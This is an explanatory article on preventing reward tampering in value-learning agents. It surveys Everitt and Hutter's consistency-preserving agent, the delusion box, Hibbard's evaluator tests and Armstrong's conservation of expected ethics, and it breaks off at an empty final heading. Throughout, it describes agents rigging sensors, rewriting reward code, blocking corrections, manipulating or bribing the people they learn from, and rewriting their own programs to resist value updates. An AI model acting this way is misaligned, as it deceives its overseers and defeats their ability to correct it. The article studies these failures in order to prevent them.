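# Preventing reward tampering in value-learning agents

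## How an agent that learns human values can tamper with its reward signal

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent inappropriately influences either the process that produces its reward or its evidence about what people value. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives a number (the reward) in return, and learns to maximize the total. Designers use the reward to convey a task. This works as long as doing the task is the easiest way to get a high reward, but a capable enough agent may find that it can alter whatever measures, computes or reports the reward. An older name for this is wireheading, after experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954 in which rats went without food to keep sending current to the pleasure centres of their brains.

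A value-learning agent is uncertain which utility function, or scoring of world states, is the right one. It treats rewards as evidence about that function rather than as the goal, and it may also learn from answers to questions or from human behaviour. Because the agent acts while it learns, it can influence the sources of its evidence, although the design seems to remove the point of wireheading, since a faked reward carries no information about what people value.

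### Three designs for a chess program

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares the main designs on a single task, in which a program plays chess and receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The simplest design maximises the reward it receives. If winning a game gives a reward of 1, a moderately capable version will try to win, because it has no other way to get that reward. A far more capable version can reprogram its sensor to always report 1 and get the same reward without beating an opponent.

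A utility maximiser instead steers towards board positions that score highly under a function written by its designer, which gives 1 to positions in which the program has won and −1 to those in which it has lost. Reprogramming the sensor doesn't change the board, so the program gains nothing by doing it. But the designer has to write the function by hand, which is easy for chess and very hard for a goal like making people happy. The function must also take the program's internal representation of the world as its input, and in a neural network the designer may be unable to read that representation.

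The value learner is meant to combine the advantages of both. Its designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for weighing them. A judge watches the board and gives rewards. The program uses these rewards to infer which positions count as wins, then tries to reach those positions.

### How a value learner chooses

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen. A prior is a probability the agent assigns before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the updated probability after seeing it. The prior over values, written C(u), is the probability the agent initially assigns to utility function u being the right one.

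Bayes' rule computes each candidate's posterior by multiplying its prior by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were right, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two utility functions have priors of 2/3 and 1/3, and the observed reward had probability 1/2 under the first and 1 under the second. Both products equal 1/3, so the posterior is 1/2 for each. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of a win (utility 1) or a loss (utility −1) has an expected utility of 0.

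Daniel Dewey described the general value learner in 2011. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes its decision rule in a slightly altered form. Given evidence e, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(u is correct | w) ]

Here w is a possible world, meaning a whole course of events, including whatever people tell the agent. The inner sum averages the world's scores under all the candidate utility functions, weighting each score by the probability that the candidate is correct given what happens in that world. The outer sum averages the results over all worlds, weighting each world by its probability if the agent takes action a. Dewey made the inner sum's weights depend on the agent's own record of actions and observations. Armstrong objects that this fails to distinguish worlds that differ in ways the agent cannot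 observe.

An agent has a reason to learn which utility function is right only if the weights on the utility functions vary from world to world. The online essay *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring a sandwich to a customer, who is either at home or at work. A correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and finding out the customer's location subtracts 0.1. If the drone starts with even odds and flies off at once, its expected utility is 0.5. If it finds out the location first, its expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because in each world the weight will have moved to the right address before the flight. A drone that judged the later flight by its present 50–50 weights would calculate 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and would never check the location. A sensible learner therefore has to judge its actions by the values it will hold afterwards, which also gives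 it a reason to influence those values.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalised the incentive to wirehead by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. Every observation passes through the box, and with each action the agent may also choose the box's program. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but an agent that maximises reward can set it to output the maximum reward of 1 forever.

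Let p be the probability the agent assigns to such a box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes that a world without a box would give the full reward every time. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 2/3 when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to raise p past the threshold.

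Giving an agent a fixed goal is not enough to keep it from using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that gains utility only when it reaches a certain goal, as judged from its observations alone. That agent also uses the box when faking the observations takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. A utility maximiser stays out of the box because its utility function scores the state of the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) described how this could work for an agent that must learn about its surroundings. The agent infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight and which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than what he is seeing. For an agent built this way, the box offers no gain in utility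 and removes information the agent needs.

Hibbard argued from two worked examples and did not prove his claim for a broad class of agents. The designer must also describe what matters before the agent has learned any model, and hope that the description matches something in the model it later learns. The model must be accurate too, though a companion paper, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that agents with bad models will fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter accept the core of the argument, but note that because the sensors are part of the world, a utility function could in principle assign high value to a world in which the sensors are broken.

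### Why learning reopens the problem

A value learner's candidate utility functions all score states of the world, as Hibbard's do. But which one the agent uses depends on a signal that it may be able to alter. Everitt and Hutter show what can result with a simple example of a chess program that can reach a neutral position or a lost game and considers two utility functions.

| | Neutral position | Lost game |
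|---|---|---|
| u₁ (correct), prior 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ (incorrect), prior 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the sensor works correctly, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, while the neutral position has 0, so the program should stay neutral. But the program can also lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports a reward of 1. Only u₂ assigns 1 to a lost game, so Bayes' rule raises the posterior of u₂ to 1 and lowers that of u₁ to 0. The program judges the lost game by this updated posterior, which gives it a value of 1, more than any option without tampering. It therefore chooses to lose and creates false evidence that losing was the goal.

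Everitt and Hutter prove that in their setting, without further restrictions, the value their learner assigns to any action equals the reward it expects to receive, so it wireheads exactly as a plain reward maximiser would. They expect the same problem for agents that infer values from what people do (inverse reinforcement learning) or advise (apprenticeship learning).

An agent with a sound model of how its reward signal can go wrong would not make the mistake in the example, because it would treat readings from a sensor it knows it has rigged as worthless. But somebody has to supply that model, and Everitt and Hutter fear that specifying it will be too hard in most settings, especially when the designers cannot read the agent's internal states.

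Dewey remarked that if the probabilities over utility functions behave properly, an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one of them. *Value learners & wireheading* questions whether this helps much in practice, because it reassures only people who already understand and trust the complete rule that turns histories into values. For learners whose updates come from people, the essay proposes asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. If it would, the design is faulty, even if the agent's only job is to pick out the nines in a set of digit images.

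### Where an agent can interfere

The reward channel is the whole path by which human judgement reaches the agent, including the people, the sensors and the code that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) collects examples of tampering at different points along this path.

Some forms of reward tampering involve the agent's sensors. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues describe a toy world in which an agent that earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so they define this kind of tampering by the link between the agent's observations and the features of the world that matter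 to the task.

An agent can also tamper with the code that turns observations into reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

When people train or correct the code that computes an agent's reward, the agent can tamper with their feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe a toy world in which the code at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the code to give +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the agent can also walk onto the settings and flip them. A goal area with one diamond and one rock scores 0 under the corrected code and 2 if both settings are +1, so the best plan for a reward maximiser is to set both to +1 and collect everything. Blocking a correction also counts as tampering, which links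 reward tampering to corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its designers correct it.

An agent can also tamper with the people it learns from. Armstrong lists what an agent that learns from answers might do without touching any machinery: put certain questions to certain people, wait until they are tired, lead them with hypothetical cases, and at the extreme bribe or threaten them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a milder and more familiar version by simulating a system that recommends political content and earns reward when users engage with it. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with early recommendations, because they then engaged more reliably with later ones that suited their new opinions. The simulation is far smaller than any real platform and does not show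 whether real platforms do this. A check on the machinery would find nothing wrong in such a case, because the clicks are genuine and the code that counts them is intact. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that existing remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to user tampering.

### Tampering and badly written rewards

A robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon discover that driving in circles is ideal. Ring and Orseau give this example of a reward that fails to express what its author meant. The robot is not tampering, because it doesn't interfere with the sensors, the code or the author. Everitt and colleagues call such cases gaming and reserve "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. The two categories are not perfectly separate, since they also class fooling the sensor as a special kind of gaming. The distinction also depends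 on the designers' intentions. An agent tampers with its reward code when it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the code to be right, and those conditions can't be determined from the agent's behaviour alone.

The same reward can be sound for one agent and open to abuse by another. Suppose a bot manages an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users to a private area if they have the right to enter. It tests for that right by checking whether the user knows a password, which 10 of the 100 users do. A bot that can only check passwords admits those 10. If it can also send users a message asking for the password, it may find the 10 sooner, but it is still learning which users already knew the password. If it can send any message, it can tell all 100 users the password, ask them for it, and admit them all, for ten times the reward.

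The password test was adequate while the bot could only ask, even though knowing a password is a poor stand-in for having permission. The test failed when the bot's actions began to affect what it was learning about. Such a learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can shift the expected outcome of the process.

Two measures recur in proposals for preventing this. One is a prior over values that the agent's policy cannot affect, so no plan changes what the agent expects to conclude, though it can still learn from the evidence it receives. The other is a ban on certain actions, such as those that would corrupt the signal. Everitt and Hutter's consistency-preserving agent combines the two by taking only actions after which its predicted rewards agree with its prior.

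## Early rules against an agent steering what it learns

Two early proposals tried to stop a value-learning agent from steering what it learns. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, required that no action change what the agent expects to believe about the right values. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that an agent give the lowest possible value to any action that raises its score by changing the people who score it.

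Armstrong calls the problem motivated value selection. Once an agent can predict the answers to its questions, its current values influence what it asks and whether it asks at all. Starting the agent with no values would not solve this, because it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Most values also give an agent a reason to prevent further changes to them. The problem is worst for an agent that learns while it acts, since it has many chances to interfere with its own learning.

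Programmers may find such steering hard to notice. The online post *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) observes that an agent could bias its learning just by choosing the order in which it processes evidence, and might predict the result better than the programmers could. This is a reason to look for a rule that removes the agent's motive to steer, rather than relying on someone to detect the steering.

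### Cake or Death

Armstrong illustrates the problem with an example named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be right. One assigns 1 unit of utility to each cake the agent bakes for someone, and the other assigns 1 unit to each death it causes. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it may ask its programmer which function is right, without losing any utility by asking. The answer would settle the question, and the agent knows that it would then do what the programmer said.

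In the naive version, the agent uses its present 50–50 weights to judge everything, including what it will do after the programmer answers. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Both answers are equally likely, so asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

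This is the same mistake the sandwich drone made, and Armstrong's decision rule avoids it. In the world where the programmer says "cake", the cake function has a weight of 1, and in the world where the programmer says "death", the death function does. The online post *Cake, or death!* calculates that asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make the naive mistake without noticing.

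The corrected rule still fails if the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at 50–50 and it causes three deaths, for a value of 1.5, so it again chooses not to ask. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability, since the agent can predict the answer but gives it no weight until someone says it.

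This can happen even if the agent isn't certain of the answer. If it thinks the programmer will say "cake" with probability q, asking is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q, which is less than 1.5 whenever q is above 3/4.

The agent can also have an incentive to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, and foresaw that the answer would be "cake", asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then accept any loss smaller than 1.5 to have someone confirm that cake is right. Armstrong notes that the agent could seriously harm people to get this confirmation.

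### Conservation of expected ethics

*Cake, or death!* traces the fault to how the agent assigns probabilities to utility functions. Its beliefs about values change when it receives an answer, but not when it works out what the answer would be. Ordinary beliefs about facts work differently, since someone who knows that tomorrow's test result will convince them they are ill should already believe it.

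The general principle is conservation of expected evidence, which Armstrong takes from a blog post of that name. Let h be a hypothesis, and suppose the agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, not-o. Its expected probability for h after the observation is

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

The expected probability afterwards therefore equals the probability now. Suppose an agent has a 0.25 chance of making an observation that would raise its probability of h to 0.8, and that failing to make it would lower the probability to 0.4. The expected probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the agent must already assign h a probability of 0.5. It can expect its belief to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

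Armstrong asks for the same property in beliefs about values. His condition, conservation of expected ethics, states that for every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

Here E means the expected value, and "correct" means only correct under the designers' learning rule, since Armstrong does not claim that moral facts exist independently of such a rule. The condition is that nothing the agent does or doesn't do can change the expected probability of any utility function.

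The condition still allows the agent to learn. If the agent doesn't know what the programmer will say, asking moves the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so the expected probability stays at 0.5. But if the agent knows the answer will be "cake", asking moves the expected probability from 0.5 to 1, which breaks the condition. To satisfy the condition, the agent must give the cake function a probability of 1 before it asks. It then assigns no value to three deaths and bakes the cake whether or not it asks.

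The effect is easier to see when the answer isn't certain. Suppose the agent expects "cake" with probability 0.9. An agent that keeps its 50–50 weights until it hears the answer values asking at 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2 and not asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that satisfies the condition already gives the cake function a probability of 0.9. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to bake a cake, which has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for three deaths. Asking is still worth 1.2, so it asks.

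*Cake, or death!* adds that the condition is equivalent to having a prior over values that is well defined whatever the agent does. A commenter on the post argued that the problem goes away if a "world" includes what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow. The world then includes the fact that the programmer would say "cake" if asked, so the weights can depend on that fact even when nobody asks.

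Another commenter suggested copying the expected probabilities from the case where the agent asks to the case where it doesn't. This works for one adviser and one question. With several advisers who might disagree, it isn't obvious which case to copy from, and the agent needs a single set of beliefs about values that accounts for what each would say.

### Statements that mix facts and values

Conservation of expected ethics is too weak. Armstrong changes the example so that the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. With even odds on the two utility functions, it plans to make three of whichever is easier to make, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

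Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell the agent that "the moral value is the hard one". After hearing this and learning which option is hard, the agent will make one of that option, certain that it is right, for a value of 1. It does better by not hearing the statement, so it avoids the source. If the source were going to say that the moral value is the easy one, hearing it would be worth 3, and the agent would go to great lengths to do so.

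The first condition doesn't rule out this behaviour, because the statement treats cake and death alike:

| Probability that the cake function is correct | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| If cake is easy | 0.5 | 0 |
| If cake is hard | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same in both columns, so the agent's choice doesn't change the expected probability of either utility function. But it does change how those probabilities depend on the facts. If cake is easy, hearing the statement moves the cake function's probability from 0.5 to 0.

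Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact h:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

If h is "death is easy", an agent that listens will conclude that the death function is wrong, so P(the death function is correct | death is easy, listen) = 0. The stronger condition then requires this probability to be 0 even if the agent doesn't listen. The same reasoning applies to cake. The agent will make the hard option either way, and it gains nothing by avoiding the source. The first condition is a special case of the stronger one, in which h is trivially true.

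An agent that meets the stronger condition and judges its future acts by its future values never avoids learning when it can learn without giving anything up. It seeks information about values only to make better decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would be indifferent to whether its values changed.

Armstrong accepts that designers might prefer an agent that is more eager to learn, at least at first, but warns that a bonus for learning brings back a motive to avoid some evidence. For example, an agent rewarded for being sure of its values would have a reason to avoid someone likely to contradict its earlier teachers. He thinks designers could at least calculate the effect of the bonus precisely if they started from an agent without one.

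Building such an agent is the harder problem. Armstrong suggests starting with rough probabilities for values and facts, then adjusting them until the equalities hold. He doesn't know whether this can work in general, or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. He also suspects that "any fact" may be too strong, in which case designers would have to limit the facts the condition covers. He gives no example of an agent that satisfies the condition, and moves on to a different design, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values.

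### Hibbard's evaluators

Hibbard came to the problem by asking how a machine could learn human values. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard relies on a survey by Muehlhauser and Helm, which concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. In one set of experiments it covered, men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard concludes that machines should learn values statistically, as translation programs learn from large samples of real language.

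A system that can do this must be powerful, but a powerful system that doesn't yet know human values is unsafe. Hibbard proposes building it in two stages. The first system only observes and produces a model of the world, including a model of each person. Meanwhile, many simpler agents act, each dealing with only one person so that none learns how society as a whole works. A second agent then uses the finished model to choose actions. It estimates how good a possible future is by using each person's model to score it between 0 and 1, then combining the scores.

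If the people living in a future score it, the agent can raise the score by changing those people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) includes an illustration of a machine that earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. Hibbard finds the same flaw in his 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as reinforcement. Such a machine might alter people so that they show more happiness.

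His first remedy was to have present-day people score the future. Inside the model, the agent shows a simulated present-day person an interactive picture of the future world and records the person's score. Operating on people's brains no longer raises the score, because the simulated person has not had the operation. The list of people is also fixed, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

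The agent needs a separate rule for counting people who die. Suppose three people would score a future at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.7. If the agent left dead people out of the average, it could raise the average to 0.9 by killing the third person. Hibbard instead counts a dead person's score as 0, so the killing would lower the average to 0.6.

These scores are only estimates. The simulated people look at the future without living in it, and Hibbard admits that human values don't meet the mathematical requirements for a utility function. He argues that the method would still rule out the worst outcomes, because almost everyone would score human extinction close to 0.

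### Whose values should the agent use?

An agent can't score the future by present values forever, because people's values change. Hibbard thinks having machines run the world by our old values would be a catastrophe, and asks whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The agent has to keep learning from people as their values develop.

Hibbard writes the score as a function of three histories, where a history is a record of the agent's actions and observations up to some moment:

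u_human_values(h_m, h_x, h)

This is the utility of history h, as judged by the people who exist at the end of history h_x, according to a model learned from history h_m. For example, a model learned from records up to 2030 might predict how the people of 2040 would score the world of 2060. The 2012 remedy uses the same date for the model and the judges. Using separate dates lets Hibbard ask who should judge as time passes.

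*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) takes up this question for an agent that learns to predict the value of its next action from the values of its past ones. The design is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't work out in advance what they would do if they had more.

One option is to score each past action by the values people held just before it. The agent then learns to follow human values as they develop, as its designers intended. But an action that changes people's values also changes how later actions are scored. Hibbard argues that this gives the agent an incentive to corrupt those values.

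Another option is to score all past actions by the values people hold at one chosen date, which the agent's program moves forward from time to time. Because every action is scored by the same values, the agent can't learn that changing people raises its score. But the agent plans as if the date will stay fixed, even though its program will move the date. Suppose its preferred plan scores 0.8 by current values, and after the next update it would switch to a plan that scores only 0.5 by the current values. Preventing the update is then worth 0.3 to the agent, so it has a reason to rewrite its own program.

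Hibbard's dilemma resembles the two versions of Cake or Death. The agent that plans with fixed judges resists new values because, like the naive agent, it judges later actions by values it will no longer hold. The agent that plans with changing judges, like the sophisticated agent, has a motive to steer towards values that are easy to satisfy. Hibbard cites Armstrong's motivated value selection as one case of what he calls an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. His term also covers an agent that must maximise utility within constraints and so has a reason to remove them. Any ban added to an agent from outside faces this difficulty.

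His solution scores each action by the values people held just before it, but gives a 0 to any action that raises scores by changing people. Scores run from 0 to 1, so this is the lowest possible score. The penalty is part of the values the agent learns to predict, so the agent has no separate rule to remove.

### Measuring a change in people

To find out whether an action changed the judges, the agent compares how different judges score the same events. Let V(n) be the score that people at step n would give to everything that has happened from the action at step i up to the present step t. Hibbard defines the difference as

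δ(n) = V(n) − V(i − 1)

where people at step i − 1 are those who existed just before the action. The events, the model and the weights given to different times are identical in both scores. A positive δ therefore means that people after the action rate the same events more highly than people did before it.

Hibbard offers three possible tests, one of which the designer must choose:

- Condition 1: δ(n) ≤ 0 at every step n from i to t.
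- Condition 2: the sum of all the δ(n) is at most 0.
- Condition 3: the sum of (n − i + 1) × δ(n) is at most 0.

Condition 1, the strictest, allows no increase at any step. Condition 2 uses the average, so a fall at one step can make up for a rise at another. Condition 3 gives later steps more weight by testing whether a straight line, starting from zero just before the action and fitted to the differences, slopes upwards.

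Suppose people just before an action would score the events at 0.60. The table shows four possible actions, with the scores given by people at the next three steps:

| Action | Later scores | δ | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59, 0.60, 0.58 | −0.01, 0, −0.02 | passes | passes (−0.03) | passes (−0.07) |
| B | 0.62, 0.59, 0.58 | +0.02, −0.01, −0.02 | fails | passes (−0.01) | passes (−0.06) |
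| C | 0.55, 0.61, 0.62 | −0.05, +0.01, +0.02 | fails | passes (−0.02) | fails (+0.03) |
| D | 0.65, 0.59, 0.58 | +0.05, −0.01, −0.02 | fails | fails (+0.02) | passes (−0.03) |

For action C, the Condition 3 sum is 1 × (−0.05) + 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.02 = +0.03. An action that passes the chosen test keeps the 0.60 score from the people who existed before the action, and one that fails gets 0.

Condition 2 allows action C even though people become steadily easier to please, because an early fall hides the later rise. Condition 3 penalizes C but allows D, which produces a large, short-lived jump in satisfaction. Condition 1 penalizes both, but it also penalizes B, where the rise is small and soon reversed. It could also penalize useful actions. Hibbard expects advanced AI to improve education and reduce poverty, and he regards both as major causes of past changes in human values. If better education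 led people to think more highly of the same events, Condition 1 would penalize it just as it would penalize brain surgery.

None of the tests penalises an action for making people harder to please. Such a change wouldn't raise the agent's scores, so it isn't cheating, but people might still want protection from it.

The ban also depends on experience. The agent gives 0 to past actions that failed the test, then has to recognise similar actions before it takes them. Hibbard says its success depends on how accurately it generalises from past to future. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would succeed, and suggests that safety may have to rest on "statistical confidence levels rather than logical proofs". This is a serious limitation when the action is corrupting people, because a single failure could do great damage. His book proposes a training period in which designers force some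 actions on the agent, such as improvements to itself, so that it can learn their effects on its values. But designers could hardly make the agent manipulate whole populations so that it can learn the effects.

Hibbard also acknowledges in the book that the full proposal is complex. It combines eight parts, including the function of three histories and the test for corruption, and he expects a design of this size to contain errors. He recommends estimating and reducing the risk of failure, since he thinks certainty is impossible for any agent acting in the real world.

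### The two rules applied to one case

Suppose an agent knows that its programmer would say "cake" if asked, but the agent could first persuade the programmer that death is better. Armstrong's condition requires the agent to assign the cake function a probability of 1 already, and to expect that probability to stay at 1 if it persuades the programmer. If the persuaded programmer then says "death", the answer doesn't change that probability. Three deaths are still worth nothing under the cake function, so the agent gains nothing by changing the answer. It may still persuade the programmer if that serves another purpose.

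For Hibbard's agent, the evidence is how the conversation changes the programmer, who would score three deaths at 0 before it and at 1 afterwards. The difference δ is +1 at each later step, so the action fails all three conditions and gets a value of 0. This gives the agent a reason to avoid persuading the programmer, even if that would have been useful for something else, but only if the agent has learned to predict the result of the conversation.

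Armstrong's rule applies before the agent does anything, and it doesn't require a way to recognise manipulation. But the agent's beliefs about values must already be consistent across every action and every relevant fact, and nobody had shown how to build such beliefs. Hibbard wrote down equations for an agent, but any real version could only approximate them. To notice that it had changed people, the agent would also need accurate models of them.

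The two also differ over what changes when an agent learns. Hibbard points out that a probability-weighted set of utility functions is itself a single utility function, which stays the same when the weights change. Armstrong's agent can therefore treat learning as finding out which candidate function is correct. Hibbard's agent has to follow people whose values do change, while excluding the changes it caused for its own benefit. His tests measure only whether scores rise, so they don't distinguish an honest change of mind from a manipulated one.

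Everitt and Hutter later built their consistency-preserving agent on a version of Armstrong's principle.

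## A fixed prior and a ban on actions: Everitt and Hutter's proposal

Everitt and Hutter presented their framework, value reinforcement learning, in July 2016 at a conference on artificial general intelligence in New York. Like the chess program that lost on purpose, the agent learns values using rewards as evidence, so the design doesn't prevent tampering by itself. But it lets designers describe tampering in terms of the agent's beliefs, so they can ban it without listing every tampering action.

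### The parts of the model

The agent takes an action a, which puts the world in a state s. A judge who knows the true utility function u* gives this state a score, u*(s), called the inner reward. In chess, the inner reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else.

The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees the observed reward r, which its sensor produces from the inner reward according to a delusion function d_s:

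r = d_s(inner reward)

A working sensor passes the inner reward on unchanged. If the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1, the delusion function turns every inner reward into 1, so even a lost game gives r = 1. The state includes the sensor's condition, so an action can change the board, the sensor or both.

B denotes the agent's predictions about the world, including B(s | a), the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s), the probability of observing reward r in state s. The agent takes its sensor into account when making these predictions, so if it knows it has fixed the sensor at 1, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty.

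The agent's beliefs about values, written C, start from the prior C(u). This prior is the same in every state, so no action can change it. It also determines C(r | s), the probability that the judge would give state s the score r, which is the total prior probability of the utility functions that score s at r. Suppose three utility functions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two score a state s at 1 while the third scores it at 0. Then C(1 | s) = 0.8 and C(0 | s) = 0.2, regardless of the sensor's condition.

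When the agent observes a reward, it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

Here C(r | s, u) is 1 if u assigns r to state s, and 0 otherwise. A reward of r in state s therefore eliminates every function that assigns s a different value and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In the example, a reward of 1 eliminates the third function and raises the others to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

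The agent updates as if the observed reward were the judge's score. Strictly, it should use the inner reward, but it has no access to that. Everitt and Hutter defend this substitution later, after introducing the ban on actions.

The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

For each state and reward that might follow the action, the agent works out what it would then believe about values and scores the state by those beliefs. It weights each score by the probability of that state and reward, then adds up the weighted scores.

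### Why the agent still maximises reward without a ban

Consider the part of the formula that sums over utility functions, for one state s and one observed reward r. Only functions that score s at exactly r survive the update. Their average score for s must therefore be r, however the remaining probability is divided among them:

Σ_u C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r

With the three functions above and a reward of 1, the sum is 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 1 = 1. Replacing the sum by r in the formula for V(a) gives

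V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

This is the expected reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises. Learning a utility function has not changed the agent's objective, because if the agent arranges to see a high reward, it will then believe in utility functions that assign high utility to its current state.

The argument works only if at least one candidate function fits the observed reward. Both functions in the chess example score the neutral position at 0, so a rigged reward of 1 there fits neither of them. The program has to lose the game because only a lost game scores 1 under some candidate. With a larger set of candidates, it might not need to lose. For example, if one function scored every position at 1, rigging the sensor would be enough in any position.

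### A test based on two predictions

B and C should assign the same probabilities to rewards when the sensor works, but they differ when the agent rigs it. Suppose a chess program has no information about which positions count as wins, and assigns equal probability to the scores −1, 0 and 1 in a certain position. Then C(1 | s) = 1/3. If the program has fixed its sensor at 1, it predicts with certainty that it will observe a 1, so B(1 | s) = 1.

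Everitt and Hutter turn this gap into a test. An action a is consistency-preserving if, for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Their agent considers only the actions that pass and chooses the one with the highest V(a).

The consistency test needs only two probabilities, which the designers can obtain from any agent whose beliefs they can query. They don't need to list forbidden actions or foresee which movements of a robot's arm might damage its camera. Ideally they would ban every action that the agent believes might alter its sensor, but they would then have to find the sensor's condition in the agent's internal representation of the world, which they may be unable to read. The consistency test is weaker than that ban because it allows actions that alter the sensor but leave the predicted rewards unchanged.

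The designers also have less to specify than they would for a general value learner, which needs a rule for interpreting every possible observation, including those from a rigged sensor. In this proposal, they supply a prior over utility functions and the predictive model that any planning agent needs.

### Why the ban removes the incentive

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose action a passes the test, and let s be any state it might lead to. Before observing the reward, the agent's expected posterior for a utility function u is

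Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
= Σ_r C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)
= C(u) × Σ_r C(r | s, u)
= C(u)

The second line uses the test to replace B(r | s) with C(r | s) and writes out the posterior in full. C(r | s) then cancels, and the remaining sum is 1 because u gives the state exactly one score. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior. This is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, applied to each possible state separately.

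The value of the action can now be rearranged:

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) × [ Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) ] × u(s)
= Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The expression in brackets is the expected posterior, so the prior C(u) can replace it, and the observed reward no longer appears. An action's value then depends only on the states it leads to, scored by the prior, so the agent gains nothing by producing evidence that favours an easier utility function. Everitt and Hutter conclude that their agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as an agent with a fixed utility function over states.

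As under Armstrong's condition, the agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change one's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

V(a) still equals the expected reward for every allowed action, so the agent still maximises reward but has fewer actions to choose from. This is why Everitt and Hutter can claim that people would control it as easily as they control an ordinary reinforcement learner, by giving more reward when they like the result.

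### The chess example with the ban

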